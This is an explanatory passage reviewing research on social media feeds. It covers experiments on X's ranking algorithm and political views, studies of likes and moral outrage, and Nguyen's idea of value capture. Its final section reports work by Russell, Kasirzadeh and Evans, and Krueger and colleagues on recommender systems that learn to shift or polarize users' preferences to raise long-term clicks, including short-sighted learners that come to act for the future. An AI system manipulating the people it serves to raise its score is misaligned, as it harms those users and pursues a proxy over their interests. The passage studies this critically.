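For most participants, the only evidence of compliance with the assigned feed is self-reports. In the full sample, 85% said they had complied. The researchers could check the feed setting of participants who installed a browser extension, and about 89% of them were on the assigned feed. People willing to install an extension may also be unusually willing to follow instructions, so compliance among everyone else could be lower. Poor compliance would normally shrink a measured effect, so it is unlikely to explain why the study found one. It could help hide an effect of switching the algorithm off, but compliance would have to be far worse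 than reported to hide an effect of 0.12 s.d.

About 18% of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and the dropout rate was nearly the same for the two assigned feeds. The results held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of people had left each group.

### What the feed showed and whom people followed

The same browser extension recorded the first 100 posts each volunteer would have seen on each feed, about 268,000 posts per feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common on both, but their share rose much less, from 32.0% on the chronological feed to 33.0% on the algorithmic one.

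Switching the algorithm on gave people somewhat more politics, but it had a larger effect on whose posts they saw. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Entertainment accounts also gained, and took up about half of the algorithmic feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts users follow explain why the effect does not reverse. In their view, the algorithm shows a user posts from activists the user has never heard of, and the user follows some of them. If the user later turns the algorithm off, those activists' posts keep arriving because the user still follows them.

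The best evidence for this comes from the chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the researchers compared what participants would see on a chronological feed. Among people who had started on that feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed, an increase of 60%. The interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points), but the two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The algorithm had evidently changed the supply of posts that it would later select from.

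The data on followed accounts are consistent with this, but limited. About half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the proportion following a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the difference amounts to roughly ten people.

Following accounts is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the study's count, only about one in ten of the people who had been on the algorithmic feed all along followed any conservative account. Unless the count missed many such accounts, continuing to follow them could keep only a minority's views in place. The algorithm also promoted liberal activists by about as many percentage points as conservative ones, yet participants did not follow more liberal accounts as a result. Something about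 the users or the activists must have made the conservative accounts more attractive to follow.

### Were the two groups different people?

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that people who were on the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it over X's default, so they may have been unusual in ways that also made them respond differently. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and to have been to college (63% against 56%), and they used X more often and more for hard news.

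Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. They weighted the participants so that the two groups matched on these traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also used the traits to predict which feed each person would have chosen. People's reactions to a change of feed depended on the feed they had actually been using, not on the one their traits predicted. If older, educated news readers were simply more responsive to a change, people who resembled chronological-feed users would have reacted more strongly whichever feed they had been on.

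These tests account only for traits that the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cannot account for something like a desire for control, which could lead a person both to reject the default and to react strongly when a researcher imposes it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same problem in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) and names stronger political leanings as another possible difference.

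The table above weakly supports the researchers' account. After seven weeks, people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one gave much the same answers as people who had been on the algorithmic feed from the start. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second held anti-Zelensky views. We would expect this if the algorithm moves people's views to a certain point and they then stay there. But the two groups differed in age, education and other respects, so the match could be a coincidence.

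Twitter's history counts against the explanation that exposure to the algorithmic feed has a lasting effect. Twitter introduced that feed in 2016, so many people who were on the chronological feed in 2023 had presumably used the algorithmic one before and should already have shown the effect. Perhaps it had faded, or perhaps it depends on the controversies and activists of the moment, and the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine were recent. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

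A better test of whether the algorithm's effects last would be to switch it on for people who had chosen the chronological feed, then switch it off again for a random half of them. If the views of that half did not shift back, the effects would have lasted, because the comparison would no longer involve two different kinds of user. Researchers could also randomly assign feeds to people who have just joined a platform. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that the effects last after the algorithm is switched off rests on comparing people who chose different feeds. The finding that switching the algorithm on changed opinions does not have this weakness, because it comes from comparing people who had all chosen the same feed.

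### Leaving Facebook altogether

Some experiments go further and have people deactivate their accounts for several weeks. Gauthier and colleagues see these experiments as support for their explanation, because people who leave a platform also lose the accounts they followed. If followed accounts keep opinions from changing, leaving should have political effects even where switching to a chronological feed has none.

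In a 2018 experiment, people who stayed off Facebook for a month became less politically polarized. Iyer describes a larger experiment in 2020, in which some of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users taking part deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the presidential election. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce self-reported votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

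The 2020 result points in the same direction as the one from X. Using the platform less was associated with less support for Trump, while more exposure to X's algorithm was associated with more sympathy for him. But the 2020 result is weak evidence and concerns a different platform. The 2018 result fits the one from X less well because it concerns polarization, and X's algorithm did not change affective polarization.

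Deactivation also changes more than exposure to followed accounts. People lose contact with friends and groups, stop seeing advertisements, and have free time to fill with television or other apps. They also learn less about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election that confirmed this loss of knowledge. It also found a slight gain in well-being, which averages 0.05 standard deviations across studies. Someone who hears less political news may hold milder opinions for that reason alone. Deactivation experiments therefore measure the effect of having Facebook at all, and cannot isolate the part due to ranking.

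### What the experiments leave unexplained

The results from Meta and X conflict less than the headlines about them. Both sets of researchers switched an algorithm off for people who were used to it and found no effect on political attitudes. The results can't be compared in the other direction, because the Meta experiments did not switch the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, therefore tells Science Media Centre Spain that the findings are complementary.

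Switching Facebook's algorithm on might not have the same effect, because the two algorithms did different things. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking in 2020 showed people less political content, while X's in 2023 showed them more. Politics also took up about half of the posts on X, compared with less than a seventh on Facebook. Experiments on other platforms may eventually help clarify this. On Bluesky, around the 2024 election, feeds ranked by engagement increased political content and moral outrage and made users worse at perceiving social norms, according to Northwestern University (2026). This change in how people see others may not come with a change in their own opinions.

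The studies also measured different things. Those on Facebook mostly measured polarization, or how far apart people are, while the one on X measured whether opinions moved to the right. If everyone moved right by the same amount, the distance between the parties would stay the same, and a measure of polarization would not detect the shift. This can't explain all of the difference in results, though, because on X mainly Republicans and Independents moved. That should have pushed the parties further apart on the issues, which the Facebook studies did test for.

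The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts users saw from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. If exposure alone changed minds, Democrats should have moved more, yet their views didn't move. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative posts persuade people who are already open to them, which is plausible, but the subgroups are too small to confirm it. Ranking also promoted each side's own activists more strongly, so Republicans may have responded more to who was posting than to the number of conservative posts.

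It is also unclear why affective polarization did not change. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, people felt worse about the other side immediately after reading political posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen. Perhaps the feeling fades within hours, or perhaps most participants had already seen so many hostile posts that seven more weeks made no difference. A feed can affect such feelings, since Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed them by altering how many hostile posts people saw.

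Finally, all of the feed experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. As in Twitter's own audit, the algorithm could still affect what people on a chronological feed saw by influencing the people they followed. Switching the algorithm off for everybody might have effects that no such experiment can detect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examined the debate on a platform as a whole and found that a chronological feed consistently made it less segregated. That result concerns who engages with whom, and it could hold even if nobody's opinions changed.

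## How likes and replies train people to express moral views

The feed experiments treated people as readers, but many users also write. They may learn what to write next from the likes and replies their posts get. Other users may also infer what the group believes from popular posts. So a feed could change how people talk about right and wrong even if reading it persuaded nobody.

### How the loop works

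Suppose a man learns that his town plans to close its library. He posts a link to the council's budget and gets four likes. The next day he writes that the councillors are a disgrace and gets sixty. He may conclude that this is how to write about the library, and neighbours who see the second post may conclude that the town is furious.

Readers account for part of the difference. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis of Twitter debates in which each word with both moral and emotional content (presumably including "disgrace") increased a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%.

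Ranking also affects how much approval a post gets, because it determines how many people see it. If 5% of readers like a post, it gets five likes when shown to 100 people and fifty when shown to 1,000, so the author sees more approval even though the readers are no keener. Objections can also help a post, because X's formula raises a post's score for predicted replies, whether or not they are friendly.

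### Approval and the next day's tweets

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether approval for moral outrage leads people to express more of it. They defined moral outrage as feelings such as anger, disgust and contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software to recognize outrage using 26,000 tweets from five public controversies, and the software was about as reliable as expert human judges.

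They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. The researchers compared how much outrage each person expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets received the day before.

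When that approval doubled, people expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For someone who would otherwise have posted four outraged tweets that day, the increase is about a tenth of a tweet. Brady and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it could add up over time, and that approval can much more than double for people with large followings. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer. If people learn most of what earns approval early on, a study of experienced users will miss much of the learning.

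The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and how much approval their other tweets got, among other things. But the likes were not assigned at random, so a growing scandal could both earn someone's outraged tweets more likes today and give that person more to be outraged about tomorrow. The result held when the researchers allowed for events that affected everybody on a given day, but that adjustment would not fully remove the influence of a controversy that only some users were following.

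### The experiments on likes and group norms

To test for cause and effect, Brady and colleagues built a simulated Twitter and ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Some saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the rest saw none. All participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each post got.

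In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both networks, and both groups learned to choose them more often. But scrolling through the networks had already influenced participants' choices. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, those who had seen an outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral network favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one. Participants in the outraged network then changed their choices less in response to likes, probably because they had less left to learn.

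In the second experiment, participants got more likes for posting whichever kind of tweet was normal in their network. Those in the neutral network learned to post neutral tweets, so likes can train people to hold back outrage as well as express it.

In the Twitter data, people whose networks were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage than their own ideology would predict, and their outrage depended less on likes. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that people who express a lot of outrage may choose to follow extreme accounts.

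The experiments are good evidence that approval and other people's example can change what people post, but weak evidence about why that happens on a real platform, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes. Participants also chose among tweets that other people had written, so they could do well without feeling any outrage.

### Mixed results on other platforms

Later studies of hate speech only partly support the learning account. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analyzed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network used mainly by American conservatives. When a hateful post got more upvotes, its author's next post was less likely to be hateful, but the author's posts in the following week were more likely to be hateful.

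Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often post again before they have seen all the approval for their last message, so learning takes time. This could explain why there was no immediate increase, but it doesn't explain a decrease. Perhaps the posts that drew the most upvotes were unusually hateful even for their authors, who then went back to their normal tone.

Studies of other platforms have had mixed results. On Gab, a network similar to Parler, likes on 1,000 hateful and toxic posts did not predict how toxic their authors' later posts were, either immediately or over three months. On X, users posted more hate speech after receiving likes and agreeing replies. A study of 1.2 million tweets by American politicians found that uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and that the politicians learned from this and became more uncivil. None of these studies randomly assigned approval,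 and hate speech differs from moral outrage, which can be directed at a real injustice.

Users seem to learn less from disapproval than from approval. In the Twitter study, users in the Kavanaugh group who got less approval than usual for their outrage expressed less of it the next day, but this effect was not reliable in the United group. Brady and colleagues suggest that users notice likes more readily than a lack of them. Parler showed downvote counts on comments but not on posts, and Markowitz and Taylor found that downvotes weakened the link between upvotes and later hostility.

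Angry replies may not have much effect either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined people whose misleading posts had received a public correction from other users. In 2,341 cases, the researchers could compare the fact-checking replies from before and after the correction appeared. An increase in outrage in those replies made no significant difference to how much the corrected users posted afterwards.

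### Readers see more outrage than writers report

People also learn what others feel from their posts, and they may misjudge it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a contentious political topic and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt (*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, 2023). A separate group of Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt.

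In all three rounds of this study, readers rated outrage about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the people who wrote the posts did. There was no such gap for happiness. The more readers used social media to learn about politics, the more they overestimated outrage, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalyzed the data and found that the researchers had accidentally duplicated some observations in these three rounds. The results held after the correction. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but finding out whether other users on other platforms behave the same way would require a new sample.

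The gap may exist because readers see anger that isn't there, because authors write more angrily than they feel, or because authors played down their outrage when a Yale research account asked about it. Brady and colleagues discuss the first two explanations and think both could contribute.

The researchers then showed 600 people one of two simulated feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in each feed had reported equal outrage on average, but one feed consisted of tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. Participants who saw that feed thought the network as a whole was more outraged. This was almost bound to happen, since the researchers had picked its tweets for seeming angrier than their writers said they felt.

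In a further, more informative experiment, the overestimated tweets led people to think that outrage was more acceptable in the network, that its members disliked the other party more, and that their views were more extreme. The Bluesky experiment, in which ranking by engagement made users worse at perceiving social norms, suggests that something similar happens on a working platform. Both experiments measured people's beliefs about others, which may differ from their own views.

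### Do people's moral convictions change?

Brady and colleagues stressed in 2021 that their conclusions concern the expression of outrage and that they could not measure the emotion itself. They say platforms might separate the expression from the emotion. If so, people might tire of feeling outraged but keep posting outrage.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect convictions to change, though perhaps more in readers than in the person who posts. The 2023 paper cites research in which people who overestimated the extremity of their group's moral attitudes then adopted more extreme attitudes themselves. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* found that people feel more punitive when they believe others also condemn an act. The man with the library post might be no angrier than before, while neighbours who believe he is as angry as he sounds move towards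 what they think is the town's view. There is some evidence for each step, but none of these studies followed people through the whole sequence.

The studies by Brady and colleagues and by Markowitz and Taylor do not show whether people who voice more outrage come to hold different moral views, because they did not measure convictions separately from posts. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* shows one way to measure convictions. Dutch participants answered four questions about how far their position on Zwarte Piet, a traditional character usually played in blackface, reflected their core moral beliefs. They answered again after reading statements by a group that was either conflict-prone or harmonious, and the researchers counted any increase in a person's score as moralization. A platform could gather direct evidence by asking similar questions before and after giving a random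 group of users more likes for outraged posts.

Alternatively, platforms may mostly reveal what people were already like. *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, a survey across many countries, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. This is evidence against the idea that likes make peaceable people hostile. People may still learn some hostility from likes, though, because those who care a lot about status may also be the quickest to notice what earns likes. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot separate cause from effect.

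### Conversation with a score

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* that Twitter also changes what people are trying to achieve when they talk. People talk for many reasons, such as persuading others, making friends or finding out what is true, but Twitter scores all conversation by likes, retweets and followers. Nguyen argues that this scoring makes conversation more exciting by giving it a simpler goal, and that people who accept the goal are no longer engaged in quite the same activity.

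Likes come from people with a variety of values, but Nguyen gives several reasons to doubt that the score reflects that variety. A like records a quick reaction, so it favours posts that readers already agree with over ones that take weeks to appreciate. The score also measures how many people approve of a post, but not how much it matters to them. A teacher may be content with a remark that matters a great deal to only two students, but that remark would score badly on Twitter. And even if likes measured approval perfectly, a community in which everyone pursued the same score would lose the variety of aims its members started with.

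In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses the title phrase for cases where a simple measure takes over in this way. Nguyen says it happens when a person has rich or still developing values, their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it to their own life. He describes a couple who skipped the opera on holiday because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits, and doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art.

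Nguyen emphasizes that value capture can leave people with values that fit them poorly. People normally adjust their values by living with them and noticing whether they feel bored, miserable or absorbed. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and this made him miserable. He was happier once he looked for elegant routes and climbed them with control. Someone who adopts a ready-made measure, even willingly, skips this adjustment. Nguyen is less sure that value capture also undermines autonomy, since everyone gets values from other people.

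Nguyen also worries about "application capture", in which people go on describing their values as before but judge their success by the measure. The man in the library example might sincerely tell a researcher that he only wants to save the library, and still decide what to post by looking at his likes. A questionnaire about his moral convictions would show no change, even though his goal in practice had changed.

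### Playing for points without caring about them

Browning and Adams (2023), in *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, dispute that Twitter gamifies communication at all. One could make a more limited objection, accepting that likes work as points but denying that people who chase them necessarily come to value them. Chess players try to capture the king but have no interest in kings after the game. A campaigner may want retweets only because they bring more people to a march. The participants in Brady and colleagues' experiments collected likes because the researchers rewarded them for it, which does not show that their values changed.

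The objection is right that a change in behaviour doesn't establish value capture, and Nguyen accepts the distinction between the two. He says that Twitter only invites people to change their values. He distinguishes captured users from those who play Twitter as a game and drop its goals when they log off, and from those who treat the numbers purely as information about their reach. He also doesn't count it as value capture when people use a measure as a stand-in and regularly check it against what they really want.

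He has two replies. The first is that playing for points can harm others even if the player's own values stay intact. In a party game about lying, everyone knows not to believe the players, but most people on Twitter take posts to be sincere, so someone who feigns fury for fun misleads them. This fits the finding that readers see more outrage than writers report. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues more generally that maximizing a stand-in for what one values can be harmful under certain conditions. That argument doesn't depend on anyone having adopted the stand-in as a value.

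The second is that people may not stay detached from the score for long. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health and realized years later that they had forgotten about health and cared only about the numbers. In an interview about his book *The Score*, he says that even philosophers, himself included, are "vulnerable as hell" (Daily Nous, 2026).

These are anecdotes, and people who never had the problem have little reason to mention it. Nguyen's systematic evidence comes mostly from outside social media. He relies on sociologists who found that most prospective law students seemed to care directly about a magazine's law school rankings, while some followed them only because employers did. A better test of capture on a platform would be what people do when the score conflicts with their purpose. If the campaigner stopped writing her most popular posts after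 learning that they were putting people off the march, the score would not have captured her.

### How ranking changes what people write

The first of Nguyen's replies suggests that ranking can matter by changing what people write, even if their own values survive. Clementson (2026) develops this point in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in which some messages are rewarded, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply available to everyone changes over time. The paper is a commentary that argues for what researchers should measure and reports no new measurements.

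Likes can change the overall mix of posts even if no writer changes their style or opinions. Research that Brady and colleagues cite found that people post more often after getting approval. Suppose two people each post about the library ten times a week, one calmly and one angrily. If likes encourage the angry writer to post 15 times a week, and the calm writer gets discouraged and posts five times, the angry share of their posts rises from half to three quarters. The shift will be larger if writers also adjust their style to what earns likes.

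Clementson argues that this explains how feed experiments can produce mixed results even when there are serious risks to the information people share. Both groups in those experiments read posts from the same pool of writers, so comparing the groups could not reveal a change that affected all the writers. Finding no effect on readers' attitudes therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on what people write, but it isn't evidence of one either.

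The size of the effect is unknown. The 2–3% change in the Twitter study is small, but it covers one day's response to one doubling of approval, and ranking acts on all writers at once for years. Politicians and activists may matter more than the average user because so many people read them. A platform could measure the effect on writers by giving the calmer posts of randomly chosen writers more reach for several months, then comparing what they write with what other writers post. To measure how the change in what people write affects readers, it would have to randomize whole communities, because people who read the same writers would otherwise see much the same posts.

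## How a system built to hold attention can learn to change its users

People learn to adjust their posts to what earns likes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the ranking software can learn too, including how to change its users.

A company that makes money from clicks trains its recommender system to get as many as possible. According to the New Statesman, Russell says the designers expected the software to do this by showing people more of what they already liked. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he argues that the software can get more clicks by sending someone a series of posts that changes them into a person who clicks more readily on whatever comes next. In his book *Human Compatible*, he adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the software could get more clicks by making users more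 extreme.

The software can do this without any notion of politics, or even of people. Russell describes its representation of each user as a list of perhaps a thousand past posts and whether the user clicked on them. The software uses many such lists to learn a rule for choosing the next post, and training adjusts the rule to raise the long-run click rate. If showing certain posts early leads to more clicks later, training will favour a rule that shows them, whatever the reason for the later clicks.

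Russell thinks the companies did not intend any resulting polarization, though he notes that their profits discourage them from changing software that works. He also says that the companies hold the data that could settle the matter, and that the evidence available to outsiders is suggestive but "not conclusive".

### When changing a user pays

Suppose a video app can show a new user cooking clips or political rants. The cooking clips average 0.3 clicks per showing. The rants average only 0.2 at first, but after seeing ten of them she comes to like them, and they then average 0.6.

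| Showings counted | Clicks from cooking clips | Clicks from rants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 14.0 |

Each of the first ten rants earns 0.1 fewer clicks than a cooking clip would have, so together they lose the system one click. After that her taste has changed and each rant earns 0.3 more, so the system recovers the loss on the fourteenth showing. Whether it shows her rants therefore depends on its optimization horizon, the number of showings ahead that it counts. With a horizon of 13 it keeps to cooking clips, and with a horizon of 14 it switches to rants.

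Some systems have no fixed cut-off and give each click slightly less weight than the one before. If this user kept watching indefinitely, rants would score higher whenever each showing had more than about 87% of the previous one's weight.

The user in this example has become harder to predict. Predicting that she would ignore each cooking clip would have been right 70% of the time at the start, while predicting that she would click on each rant would be right only 60% of the time at the end. So Russell's emphasis on predictability is narrower than his argument requires. Such an objective rewards any change that produces more clicks, and making users more predictable is only one way to get them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, mention two other reasons a change in taste might produce more clicks: a platform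 may have more posts to suit some tastes than others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to slide from "changing users would pay" to "feeds are changing users because it pays". There are really three claims here:

- the objective rewards certain changes in users;
- a training method could find those changes;
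- the systems that platforms actually use have found them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) name these stages in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way.

The incentive is hard to deny. A feed could alter someone's tastes in many ways, and it would be strange if none of them led to more clicks. But a system can only learn from what it has tried. If the video app never shows anybody ten rants, its training data won't include the jump from 0.2 to 0.6, and it won't find the best strategy in the table.

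### Software that polarized simulated users

Researchers can use simulated users to study whether training can find such a strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) did this for reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender system influencing someone's opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement.

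In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article, about federal politics. Future clicks therefore depend on interests that the software cannot observe. Since reading can change those interests, the software can affect its later rewards by changing what the user is interested in.

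In the simulation, the software made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also built in a backlash, in which articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. They based this on studies that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

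The software showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leaning. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, though these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not do this with centrists, because it could not use the backlash to influence them. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the software used the same strategies on partisan users it had not been trained on.

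In the second quarter, the system chose articles that people rarely clicked on. A system that only gave people what they liked would not have done this, so the software had evidently learned to give up some clicks to gain others later.

The sacrifice gained the system surprisingly little, since a crude alternative earned about as many clicks by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on the polarizing strategy when a safer one was almost as good. One could also take it as good news, since a platform in this position could forbid tampering and lose few clicks. The comparison is imperfect, however. About three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the crude rule caused some backlash too.

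The backlash is the weakest part of the simulation. In the seven-week experiment on X, the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, and their views did not move in either direction. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning can find a way of changing users if one exists and is this simple, but it does not show whether one exists for real users.

### Short-sighted software that acts for the future

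A company could try to avoid the problem by training its software to count only the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works, using a game in which a player faces its own previous move. In each round the player cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A player that counts only the current round should therefore defect. Cooperation is the warning sign in this game, because it means that the player is giving up points now to improve its later position.

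Ordinary short-sighted learners defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large groups with frequent replacement. Each learner still optimized only for the current round, but those that happened to cooperate made their own next round easier, so they scored better and were copied.

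Even without this selection, a learner set to ignore the future kept cooperating in three of five runs. It was misled by a correlation between cooperation and good scores, which arises because a player that cooperates now has usually also cooperated in the previous round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Each article at the top of the page increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Adding the selection process made the software predict clicks more accurately and made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built the change in interests into the simulation, so they showed only that selection increased it.

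The audience also changed, often until nearly all the readers were of one type. A system can improve its average predictions by driving away the people it predicts badly. A platform's users may become more extreme over the years because the moderates leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

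Something similar could happen inside a company without any automatic selection. Suppose its staff test five versions of the ranking for a month and keep whichever brings the most users back. If one version does better because it has changed people's tastes, the staff will choose it without knowing why it did better. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and a few trials a year would select much more weakly than their software did. Still, a system optimized only for the next click can be chosen for its effects over a whole month.

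### What platforms have disclosed

The usual objection to Russell is that most recommender systems optimize only for the user's next response. Carroll and colleagues agreed in 2022 that this was the traditional design, but they described a growing trend toward optimizing for long-term engagement and said that such work at YouTube and Meta had improved real-world performance.

Companies have published some of this work. In 2018, Facebook released Horizon, a platform for applying reinforcement learning, which Kasirzadeh and Evans cite as evidence that the company had begun to build such methods into its products. Facebook also described using reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. In 2019, a YouTube researcher gave a talk on reinforcement learning for the site's recommendations. A 2023 paper applied it to user retention in a short-video service, which the paper's title calls "billion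 scale".

X's published formula is evidence against this, because it uses only predictions of what a viewer will do with the post being scored. One of those actions, following the author, does affect what the viewer sees later. The formula also doesn't show how X's staff choose the weights, and they could choose them with longer-term effects in mind.

The objection therefore holds for some feeds but not others. But planning over a long horizon is not evidence of tampering. In the forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) gives the example of software that introduces someone to a YouTube channel because they will probably watch the follow-up videos. That system gets later clicks by showing people something they already had a taste for. Another participant says that a system without any planning might have done just as well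 with Facebook's notifications.

zdgroff also doubts that current software could detect the benefit of changing people, because random variation and the immediate gains from showing people what they already like would swamp it. The small size of the effects found on X supports this. To exploit a shift like that, a system would have to connect a slightly higher click rate in September with particular posts from July, while news, friends and everything else in people's lives were also affecting what they clicked on. On the other hand, a large platform has billions of users, and effects that are invisible in one person can be clear in the average.

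A participant called reallyeli offers a simpler explanation for extreme posts in feeds, which is that people click on them. A system that counts only the next click would therefore show them, and its users might become more extreme as a result. Reallyeli suggests asking whether training would still select the same system if extreme posts did not affect how predictable people are, and guesses that it would.

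Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits tampering if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's tastes. Nobody can hold real users' tastes fixed, but a company that trains its system on simulated users could test for exploitation by fixing their tastes, training the system again and comparing the two results.

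In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell says in the podcast that the algorithms "have learnt to manipulate people", though he bases this on mathematical models that he and others built. The models show that software can learn to do this, and the disclosures show that some companies have used the kind of method that could learn it. Neither shows that a working feed has learned to change its users because doing so helps hold their attention.

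### Feedback loops without planning

Feeds may change people even if no system has learned to do so. Suppose a listener is 30% likely to click on jazz and 30% likely to click on folk, and her first click happens to be on jazz. The software now rates jazz slightly higher, so it recommends more jazz. If every recommendation makes her one percentage point more likely to click on jazz, after twenty of them she will click on jazz half the time and on folk still 30% of the time. Her record will suggest that she was a jazz fan all along, even though she would have become a folk fan if her first click had been on folk.

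*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes loops of this kind mathematically. In its model, the recommender is designed to learn each user's tastes as if they were fixed, but they drift towards whatever it recommends. The outcome depends heavily on how often the system recommends something new instead of repeating what has worked, and systems that mostly repeat can polarize users' tastes.

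Earlier models that Kasirzadeh and Evans survey gave similar results. In one, less random news recommendations made the software more effective and its readers' opinions more polarized. In another, engagement rose while the diversity of people's tastes fell. But all of these models are built on assumptions about how recommendations affect tastes, usually that people are drawn towards what they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the opposite, a backlash. Both assumptions lead to polarization, which is a reason not to treat agreement between such models as evidence about people.

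D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a feedback loop with real people. They first measured how 432 Americans chose from lists of news articles. People clicked more on articles near the top and on articles from their own political side. Those with the strongest views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everybody else.

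Then 1,534 other people each chose one article from a list of ten on each of four topics, and every choice changed the list the next person saw. Under one rule, everyone shared a list and each click counted for one point. Under the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people had separate lists, and a like or share added 100 points to the click.

Under the second rule, clicks on the most extreme articles from a person's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. People with strong views liked the extreme articles more, which moved those articles up the list, where people with milder views then clicked on them. On the list for right-leaning users, articles from the most right-wing outlets had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 on the shared list. Centrists did not change their behaviour significantly.

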